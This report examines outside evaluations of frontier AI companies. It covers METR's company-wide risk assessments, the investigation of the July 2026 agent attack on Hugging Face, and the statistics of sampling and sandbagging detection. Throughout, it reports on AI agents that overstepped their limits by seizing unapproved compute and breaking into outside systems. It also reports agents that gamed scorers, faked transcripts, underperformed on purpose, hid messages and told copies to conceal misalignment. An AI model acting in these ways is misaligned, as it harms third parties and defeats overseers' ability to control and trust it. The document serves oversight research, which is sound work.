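The difference between 1.97 and two is only 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely. METR's estimate for October was about two, and a figure of 1.3 or three would not have surprised most of its team. If an estimate of 1.97 were that uncertain, and as likely to be too low as too high, the true figure would have nearly an even chance of being above two. Anthropic believed its central estimate was probably too high, which would reduce that chance, but not enough to justify a flat "not yet". METR suggested the wording "roughly two", from which readers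 would have understood that the company might already have crossed its threshold.

METR judged that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe and that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold should give warning before models become dangerous. A company whose research has doubled in speed may still have models that cannot cause a catastrophe, but it has less time to prepare for models that can.

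Part of the difficulty is deciding what a doubling should be measured against. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the public claim as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI, but the threshold compares today's pace with an earlier one. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, with AI responsible for eight of the extra 10. Progress is twice as fast as before, but without AI the models would still gain 12 points a year, so AI has made progress only about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

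A company in that position could truthfully say that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, even though it had met the first part of the threshold and AI was the main cause. This ambiguity does not explain the difference between Anthropic's two versions, since the private version discussed exceeding the same factor of two.

METR also compared recent progress with an earlier average, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI helped much. If the earlier average was 10 points a year but the fastest sustained rate was 12, a company would need to gain 24 points a year, not 20, to cross the threshold. METR's estimate that progress roughly doubled could therefore be correct even if Anthropic has not met its own definition.

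Anthropic's report and METR's estimate of the pace also apply to different dates. The report covered the situation on 15 July, a month before publication, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thought a month was now quite a long time. METR's estimate is for October. If progress was still speeding up over the summer, Anthropic could have been below the threshold in July and above it three months later. That would fit dprkay's lower estimate of the pace for much of 2026.

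By early November, Anthropic had changed its public position, saying in a document filed in preparation for selling shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The words "observe or expect" in the definition may support her view, because a company that expects its progress to double very soon could arguably meet the definition before it has measured the change.

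## How is a whole company assessed rather than a single model?

Outside evaluators have mostly tested one model at a time, shortly before its release. That timing suits a product like a car, which hardly anyone drives before it is sold, but developers of frontier AI use their new models internally before customers get them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) puts this period at weeks or months, and notes that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

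### What a test before release can miss

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three dangers that begin before release. Thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act on aims nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research. A pre-release test run after weeks of internal use does not reduce the risk during those weeks. If the company never releases the model, the test may not happen at all.

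METR still considered testing before release necessary, because it can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime. But it also wanted companies to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before staff began to use it widely. This is partly because training is hard to undo. Even if a company stops using a model, someone could still steal the weights.

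Models under internal testing have since harmed outsiders by breaking into other organisations' systems. By September 2026, GovAI had listed such incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

The danger also depends on what a company lets its agents do. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be dangerous with an engineer's access to the company's servers. Staff may also use a version with fewer safety filters than the public one. GovAI points out that developers constantly retrain their internal models and give them new tools and permissions, so an outside evaluator would struggle to keep an accurate copy of the setup.

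Testing only the finished model can also miss what happened during training. GovAI cites research on OpenAI's o3 in which the model's written remarks about being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% over one stretch of training. It also cites Apollo Research's finding that signs of scheming can increase during training and later disappear from a model's written reasoning, even if the tendency remains.

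A company-wide assessment addresses some of these gaps, at the cost of others.

| | Test of one model before release | Assessment of a company over a fixed period |
|---|---|---|
| What sets the date | The developer's plan to release a model | A schedule that does not depend on releases |
| What it covers | One model | The models in use at the company, and how the company oversees them |
| What it helps to decide | Whether to release the model or add safeguards | Whether the company has its own agents under control |
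| What it can miss | Models that stay inside the company | Models that arrive after the period ends |

When an assessment covers a fixed period, a company cannot postpone scrutiny by delaying a release. Evaluators can also repeat the assessment to see whether the risk has grown. But the conclusion applies only to that period, and the company may start using a much stronger model the following week.

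### Four companies, one month

In its November 2025 progress report, METR announced a plan to assess each developer as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry. The idea came from its work on GPT-5 earlier that year, when it considered the danger from near-future models as well as from the model OpenAI was about to release.

The first attempt was the pilot that became the *Frontier Risk Report*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra led the work, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. According to METR, each company provided access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its AI was improving. METR also used its own tests of public models, the system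 cards that developers publish with new models, and the findings of one of its researchers, who had spent three weeks testing oversight inside Anthropic.

METR wrote a private report for each company, got approval for the non-public evidence it wanted to use, and then published a single report on all four on 19 May.

If a company withdrew before approving any of its information, METR would not reveal that it had taken part. METR offered this confidentiality partly to protect its working relationships with developers.

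When a company withdraws from an assessment without the public being told, the industry can look safer than it is. Suppose six companies join and the two with the worst results leave. The report could be accurate about the remaining four, but a reader who took them as typical of the industry would be too optimistic. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the terms would have prevented the public from finding out if it had.

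The option to leave may also have been necessary to get any report. No company had been through this process, and none could know what METR would find. GovAI lists exit clauses among the ways to reassure developers who fear damage to their reputation. A compromise might be to let a company leave but allow the evaluator to disclose the departure, which would give companies some reason to stay even if they disliked the results. METR acknowledged that its pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for disclosure.

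### Could agents have started a rogue deployment?

At the four companies, METR concentrated on misalignment, in particular the risk of a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It left aside theft and misuse by employees. In a rogue deployment, an agent with a difficult assignment might, for example, start several copies of itself on the company's computers without telling the employee who gave it the work. The agent could do this without being hostile to people, but nobody would be supervising the copies, and they would be running inside a company with an enormous amount of computing power.

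METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful things agents can do, motive is whether they might try, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. A rogue deployment requires all three, so strong evidence that one is missing would rule it out. METR also asked how well a deployment would survive different levels of security and monitoring, because an agent that escapes one busy employee's notice might not survive an investigation.

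**Means.** METR used six benchmarks (four of them its own), open-ended challenges and information on how the companies used agents. It found that agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. In *Landmark new METR report* (2026), Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, says the best models completed almost all of METR's software tasks, including some that would take a professional 10 or 20 hours. These models could also have set up further agents using about as much computing power as the employee they worked for.

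Agents did much worse when they could not learn from the results of many small attempts. In one test that 80,000 Hours describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs. An AI that Andon Labs had put in charge of a shop in San Francisco ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale.

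This weakness matters a great deal for a rogue deployment, because agents cannot learn by trial and error if one visible mistake might start an investigation. Suppose each risky step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others. An agent would then complete ten such steps unnoticed about 60% of the time, but 50 steps only about 8% of the time. An agent may therefore be able to carry out a small rogue deployment but not a large and lasting one.

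METR also had more direct evidence of poor judgement. Its researcher at Anthropic wrote 32 strategies for evading oversight, half of which would work, and Anthropic's best internal models were close to chance at identifying which ones. But with only 32 strategies, random guessing would get between 11 and 21 right about 95% of the time, so the test could miss a small amount of real skill.

**Motive.** METR collected incidents in which agents had misbehaved. Some came from system cards and other public reports, some from the companies in private, and some from cheating on METR's own tasks. METR placed them on a public chart with two scales:

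- *overreach*: how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, for example by using resources it was not supposed to have;
- *deceptiveness*: what the agent did to avoid detection or hide the evidence, for example by lying to the user.

Two of the cases that 80,000 Hours recounts show the difference between overreach and deception. The first is mainly overreach. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to solve a problem with the help of an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account for GPT-3.5 had run out of credit. Opus noted that the scoring program checked only the answer, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. The second case is closer to deception. A model obtained the answer key to its own test and deliberately made its answer slightly worse, because a perfect score might have looked suspicious.

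The first case is more relevant to rogue deployments because the agent found unapproved computing resources to finish its work. Agents often have limited computing resources, and training rewards them for appearing to complete the task, so they have an ordinary reason to look for more computing power.

Cheating was much more common on hard tasks. On one programming task that METR had made very difficult, Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80% of the time. Developers usually report much lower rates, which 80,000 Hours attributes to easier tests. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but it may be more relevant to AI research, where companies want agents to attempt their hardest problems.

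The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes misbehave in these ways, but weak evidence of how often they do. Companies that watch their agents more closely will find more incidents, and the companies chose which private cases to report. METR therefore also considered what the companies rewarded in training and what they found when they tried to provoke bad behaviour. It gave little weight to benchmarks of misaligned tendencies or to artificial demonstrations.

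**Opportunity.** METR found that the companies' safeguards caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them survive a determined response. METR was judging what agents could have done, and it did not rule out that even a small attempt would have failed.

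80,000 Hours summarised the result as AI models being able to start small rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals", which can be read as claiming more than METR's evidence supports. In most of the incidents, the agent was trying to finish an assigned task or appear to finish it, not to gain long-term power. However, an agent that secretly takes over computers to finish a task is still outside its developer's control while it does so.

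The reassuring part of the conclusion depends mostly on agents' limited abilities at the time. METR predicted that this protection would weaken and that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

### What pooling four companies gains and loses

The public is at risk if any one developer loses control of its agents, so an assessment of one company covers only part of the risk. If four companies each had an independent 5% chance of a serious incident in a given year, the chance of at least one incident would be about 19%, even though each company could accurately describe its own risk as fairly low. METR therefore wanted to assess the industry as a whole.

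Evidence from several developers also makes it easier to tell a common problem from one company's mistake. If only one company's agents cheated on hard tasks, the likely cause would be that company's training. METR found such cheating across the industry, and 80,000 Hours reports that METR's conclusion about small rogue deployments applied to all four companies.

Pooling probably made the companies more willing to share embarrassing information, since METR could use it without saying whose it was. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Readers therefore know that safeguards varied, but not which company most needs to improve. The report would barely help a customer choose between two developers, and a company with poor safeguards could benefit from the reputation of the others. According to 80,000 Hours, METR also did not say whether it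 had tested Mythos Preview.

Anonymity also makes the summaries less useful to developers. Cotra argued in September that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing it privately is socially and legally difficult. To copy a competitor's method, a company needs to know in some detail how it works. An anonymous summary may show a company that another does better without helping it catch up.

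The anonymity was also uneven. METR's report named Anthropic as the company where a METR researcher had tested oversight from inside, and described weaknesses he had found. The test had begun separately, on the initiative of an Anthropic employee. The other three companies had not yet hosted one, so METR had no comparable findings about them. 80,000 Hours warned readers not to conclude that Anthropic was unusually vulnerable, since it was only the first to host such a test.

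According to GovAI, voluntary assessments can expose well-intentioned companies to legal and reputational risks that companies avoid by staying out. Giving every participant the same tests would make the comparison fairer, and METR could then publish results by company without penalising the most open one. But some companies might refuse to take part on those terms, and a ranking would tempt the rest to prepare for the tests instead of improving their safeguards more generally.

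### The second round

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. On 5 December, its home page listed no second Frontier Risk Report and described its pilot risk assessments in the past tense. There was no public sign that the next round had begun, but it could have started privately, since METR published the first report nine weeks after the assessment period ended. The home page also names Amazon, along with the original four, as a partner in pilot risk assessments, but doesn't specify which exercise Amazon joined.

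In the meantime, METR's closer studies of Anthropic's research and of a single OpenAI training run leave out Google and Meta.

The delay matters because the pilot's reassuring conclusion depended on what agents could not do in early 2026, and agents have since improved. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had found that research-related abilities were improving rapidly, and the best models could finish software tasks that take people about a week. Software was already the agents' strength in March, so this does not show that they have become good at strategy or concealment. A second round could retest strategy and concealment on the models the companies now use internally.

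## How do outsiders reconstruct an incident after it has happened?

An incident investigation starts from something agents did, unlike METR's company-wide assessment, which judged what they could have done. In the most detailed public example, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, to investigate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

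### The attack

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI had turned some safeguards off for the test. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

The ExploitGym benchmark unintentionally includes programs that are impossible to break into through the specified flaw, an estimated 30–40% of the total. Many agents given these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them left a request for help on an internal service that other agents used, and within hours more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the agents downloaded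 four private code repositories.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it the next day to the attack on Hugging Face, and disclosed it on 21 July. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

### Seven questions and a fixed period

On 29 July, METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions:

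1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the benchmark contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI requested the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had proposed shortly before. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR made that proposal when it called on companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. But the agreement left out three subjects from METR's proposal: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other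 circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how OpenAI investigated the incident and planned to prevent another.

OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose those dates because an agent first gained administrator access to the internal service on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Nearly all the evidence the investigators saw came from the final week. They could not examine the messages agents had been leaving one another since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

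OpenAI's technical report contains details that an investigator with a wider remit would probably have followed up. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board. They advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. OpenAI also wrote that the research model was being trained while agents had an unintended message board and internet access. Training may therefore have rewarded agents for using such boards, in which case the July attack was partly learned behaviour. An OpenAI researcher gave the investigators a related explanation, that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators could not look into it.

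### Was the evidence complete?

The investigators worked mainly from *transcripts*, the records of each agent's reasoning, actions and results, and from a copy of the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, partly to learn how the company had put the data together. OpenAI invited them for two days, but they came back twice and spent six days on site in total.

| Days on site | Transcripts they had | State of the investigation |
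|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Too little evidence for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Nearly all the relevant agents were included |

OpenAI had chosen the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. These transcripts help investigators follow the break-in, but investigators can't use them to work out how many agents used the message board without taking part.

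Wijk and colleagues measured how complete the transcripts were by taking random messages from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Complete transcripts would have included the writer of every message. Of 100 messages sampled after the second visit began, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators found the writers of only three. With such a small sample, the true share of attack messages whose writers were in the transcripts could plausibly have been anywhere between 4% and 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and found writers for 25%, which narrows the range to about 20–30%. The actual share was probably slightly higher because the search missed some writers.

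The investigators had already asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI decided to continue with the existing set, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything they wanted. After the tracing test showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a larger set, this time by searching for every ExploitGym transcript from the two models that mentioned the message board's location. This rule depended less on anyone's judgement about which agents mattered.

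The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more, but could not identify an author for the last one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because some transcripts ended early or had gaps where an agent's computing environment was reset.

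With one author missing in a sample of 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, so "well over 95%" is a reasonable best estimate but slightly more confident than this sample alone can support. The 93 exact matches are compatible with a true share between 86% and 97%. Even 86% is much higher than the share the investigators had on the second visit, which was perhaps 30%.

Tracing can only test whether the transcripts account for messages that still exist. If agents had deleted a message before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, the sample could not have included it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed, and thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way. They could not rule this out, partly because agents had gained much greater access to OpenAI's systems by 19 July. Agents also communicated outside the main board, though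 OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the internal service. The investigators found that figure plausible but did not check it carefully.

The investigators received about 1.2 million board entries, but agents had split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces, each stored as a separate entry. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators counted just over 70,000 messages and files.

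### Putting events in order

To say that one agent gave another an idea, an investigator has to know which of them had it first. The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between:

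t = t₁ + (k/n)(t₂ − t₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are two known times, n is the number of steps between them, and k is the number of steps from t₁ to the step being dated. If an agent saw 14:00 on its clock and then 14:20 after 40 more steps, the formula gives 14:05 for the tenth of those steps.

The investigators tested this by hiding about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimating each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions, which also agreed well with the estimates. The test used places where known times were close together, so errors are likely to be larger where an agent rarely saw a clock. The method is accurate enough to show hundreds of agents turning to Hugging Face over a day, but it is less reliable for deciding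 which of two agents made a discovery first.

### Looking for altered records

The investigators found that some agents had faked the results of commands in at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7% of the total. A general search for deception had missed this, and Cotra (2026) recalls in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the team discovered it only on the second-to-last day.

All the alterations the investigators found were small experiments and easy to recognise. In one, the false result was the word "SPOOFTEST". The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the program that scored their answers, not the people who might later read the record. The agents also tried to erase earlier parts of their transcripts, but the investigators saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July.

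The true number of altered transcripts is probably higher than 96, because the search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. Skilful alterations would also be harder to find than crude ones. The investigators argued that agents would probably have progressed from crude tests to perfect forgery in stages, and that some of the intermediate attempts would have been visible. This argument is sensible, but it would be stronger if the search had reliably caught the crude cases.

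The altered results could mislead an investigator about whether a particular command worked, but they would hardly change the number of agents found to be using the board. The evidence about motives comes mostly from the agents' chain of thought, which they did not seem interested in manipulating. The investigators searched for attempts to do so and found none. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have been much sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. In future incidents, agents may not reveal their reasoning as openly.

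### Using AI agents as investigators

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. If they averaged two million tokens each, they would contain about two billion words, and one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 years of full-time work to finish them.

The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free model use and raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR accepts free use of this kind but took no payment for the investigation.

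The main method was a *sweep*, in which the model read every transcript in full, looking for one kind of behaviour, such as trying to warn a person. It listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated each from one to five for importance. Another agent then studied the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote a summary. The investigators ran 12 sweeps over the full set and read selected passages themselves. Their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which was too much for three people to check thoroughly in six days.

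The AI analysts made mistakes that a careful person probably would not have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it replied that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was.

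GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis, especially since reading about agents helping one another might have encouraged it to do the same. They noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have detected one. Even a model that isn't lying may not report other agents' behaviour if it considers that behaviour normal.

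Each result can be judged by how large an error it would take to change it. For example, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which one did. If the analysts had carelessly missed half of all such cases, the true number would be six to 12, still less than 1% of the transcripts, so the finding that agents rarely considered it would hold. The finding would be wrong if the analysts had systematically hidden cases, and running the same model again would be a weak check against that.

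A model from another developer might have caught some of the errors, since it would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's tendencies. But sending the transcripts to a competitor's model could expose OpenAI's secrets, and running an outside model on OpenAI's own computers would take time to arrange. The investigators could also read more of the evidence themselves when a result depended on a few passages. They did this where they could, but passages were often hard to understand without reading much of the surrounding text.

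### What the investigators found

The evidence is strongest on scale. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another took part in the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The search for transcripts that mentioned the board and the tracing test provide good support for the figure of 1,200. The figure of 700 depends more on the AI analysts, who had to decide what counted as taking part, and some of the 700 may have joined only briefly. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined.

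The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scoring worked. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledged that its author, like others, had previously believed the agents were trying to get the answers to their test.

The investigators based this partly on 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI analyst found that 97 had shown interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most had more than one reason for joining. When the analyst picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Agents that joined at quieter times may have had different reasons.

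The agents' existing knowledge is better evidence. Wijk and colleagues report that within about four hours, the agents had found and confirmed a way to work out the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scoring program would examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Stealing a list of flags would not have got them past this check, but learning how the scoring worked might have. In fact, OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks.

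OpenAI describes the motive differently in its own account of the break-in, writing that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host "models, datasets, and solutions" relevant to their tasks. This is compatible with the outside finding, since many agents had both motives, but someone who read only that passage would probably think the agents were looking for answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI and the outside investigators published on the same day. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

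The transcripts show agents dividing up work, assigning one another tasks and agreeing on rules for shared projects, as well as copying one another's tricks. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing but would give the others information. The investigators judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time. They were less sure how much of this activity was useful, since the agents never found a general way past the check they imagined, and some projects may have been based on misunderstandings.

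The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and sometimes questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. These doubts rarely changed what agents did. The finding that they recognised the attack as unintended comes from a search of only ten to 30 transcripts, which is enough to show that this was common but not exactly how common.

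The investigators also found many attempts to get round automated security checks, but only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive people. This result is among the less certain ones, because the sweep could easily have missed a few serious cases and depended on a model whose assessment of one deception had already proved too lenient.

On the last of the seven questions, the investigators concluded that ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for ways to cheat, and large budgets gave some of them several days to do it. The agents' reasoning supports this explanation, but the investigators could not test it by experiment because OpenAI had shut down the research model after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. With access, the investigators could have given some copies only solvable tasks and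 others a mix of solvable and impossible ones, then compared how often they tried to cheat. Without such an experiment, nobody can tell how much of the behaviour came from the benchmark rather than the model's training.

### Is it a good precedent?

Peter Wildeford's comparison with a plane-crash investigation applies most clearly to the scope. OpenAI chose the dates, and the agreement kept outsiders from judging its safeguards or its response, the subjects on which a company has the most reason to avoid criticism. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published report and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

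Wijk and colleagues nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent precedent". They valued being brought in while OpenAI was still investigating, before it had settled on its own explanation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, and its staff answered questions during an unusually busy period. It also invited them back when their drafts described gaps in the evidence. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They acknowledged that this had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but stood by their conclusions.

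Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to make this much public. The outside investigation improved on an internal one alone by giving the public a better explanation of why the agents acted as they did and a tested estimate of how complete the evidence was. Without the return visits after the planned two days, the team would have missed most of the attack and the altered transcripts.

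But more days on site could not have made up for the limited scope. The investigators could establish in detail what agents did in one week of July, but not why training had produced agents that would do it, or whether OpenAI should have stopped them in June. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the investigators could not examine what they did with it. Critics quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that could compel companies to provide documents and testimony, though a voluntary agreement could also have covered more.

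## Which claims can an outsider confirm, and which rest on trust?

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack read the agents' transcripts, used random messages to estimate how many transcripts were missing, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts they received were unredacted. Most outside evaluations rely on a similar mix of direct tests, samples and attestations, and a dishonest developer would have to defeat each in a different way.

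### Three grades of evidence

In a *direct test*, the evaluator sets the tasks and scores the results. For example, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its own software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, the model hid attack code in its interim submissions to learn about the secret tests that would decide its score. METR could see this in its own records, without relying on OpenAI. A dishonest developer could defeat a direct test by connecting the evaluator to a different model, or by training the model to do badly on the kinds of task the evaluator uses.

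A *sample* lets an evaluator judge many cases by examining a few, as the Hugging Face investigators did with their random messages. A dishonest developer could remove the damaging cases before the evaluator draws the sample.

An evaluator takes an *attestation* on trust, as METR did with OpenAI's written answers about GPT-5 in August 2025. A developer could mislead the evaluator just by writing something false or leaving out something important.

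Readers of an evaluation see less of the evidence than the evaluator does. After Anthropic redacted parts of the assessment of its research, METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal, Bot Mutiny reported. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even a reader who trusts METR to be honest therefore can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion.

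### Why "it can" is easier to show than "it cannot"

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something. The evaluator can inspect the run, rule out cheating and try to repeat it. A failure is harder to interpret. The task may have been too difficult, but it's also possible that the prompts were poor, the budget was too small, or the model refused or deliberately underperformed. To show that a model *cannot* do something, an evaluator has to rule out these other explanations, as well as the possibility that a better method nobody has tried yet would succeed.

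METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating. When METR counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate was over 270 hours, far beyond what its tasks could measure reliably. When it excluded the runs with cheating, it lost all the data for several informative long tasks. The estimate was then 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work.

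METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

This is awkward for evaluators because the most important safety claims, including the one METR's reviewers of Anthropic relied on in October 2026, are often about what a model cannot do.

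### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose an evaluator checks 100 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no misbehaviour. If the true rate of misbehaviour is p, the chance of drawing 100 clean transcripts is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The evaluator can find the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

A true rate above about 3% would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the evaluator can rule it out at 95% confidence. Any lower rate remains plausible. If a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a week, a rate just under 3% would mean nearly 3,000 cases of misbehaviour a week.

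Dividing three by the number of cases gives the approximate limit. The table also shows that the limit doubles if reviewers miss half of the misbehaviour in the cases they review.

| Random cases checked, none bad | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) | The same, if reviewers miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Small samples are likely to miss rare but serious behaviour. If an agent sabotages one task in 10,000, a sample of 100 tasks has about a 1% chance of including a sabotaged one.

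The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose the 100 transcripts come from ten groups of agents, and the agents in each group copy one another. The sample then contains little more information than ten independent cases. Ten clean cases are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

The limit doesn't hold if the developer chooses the cases. A company with 10,000 transcripts, 2,000 of them bad, could hand over 100 clean ones, or 5,000 if the evaluator asked for more. The selection can also be skewed without any dishonesty. OpenAI's early searches for relevant transcripts missed most of the Hugging Face attack, apparently because of how the searches were done.

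An evaluator can protect itself by getting a list of all the cases and choosing from it at random, but it then needs a reason to believe the list is complete. It would help to compare the list with a separate record, such as the agents' message board or the company's computing bills, because the developer would have to falsify both in the same way to hide a case.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

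Even an honest developer may give an evaluator misleading results, because the model may behave differently in a test. *Sandbagging* is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Evaluation awareness* is when a model recognises that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour and can make it look less capable or better behaved than it is. A model that recognises a test does not necessarily sandbag. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them, and tried very hard to find out how.

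Evaluators look for sandbagging (strategic underperformance) mainly by reading the model's chain of thought. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. The same review found many cases of cheating, so it could catch at least some misconduct.

Another METR experiment found that this method was more reliable when the model's reasoning was more complex. METR gave models clues to questions that they could not otherwise have answered. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that it had done so. The method should therefore be better at catching a model that carefully works out which tasks to fail than one that just gives a wrong answer to an easy question.

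Evaluators can also investigate odd results, such as a model failing tasks its weaker predecessor could do or scoring far below the trend. Comparing tests with ordinary use may reveal a difference in behaviour, because a model has less reason to think it is being tested during routine work. OpenAI told METR about incidents during internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. In its own tests, METR saw the model reason a good deal about the evaluation environment.

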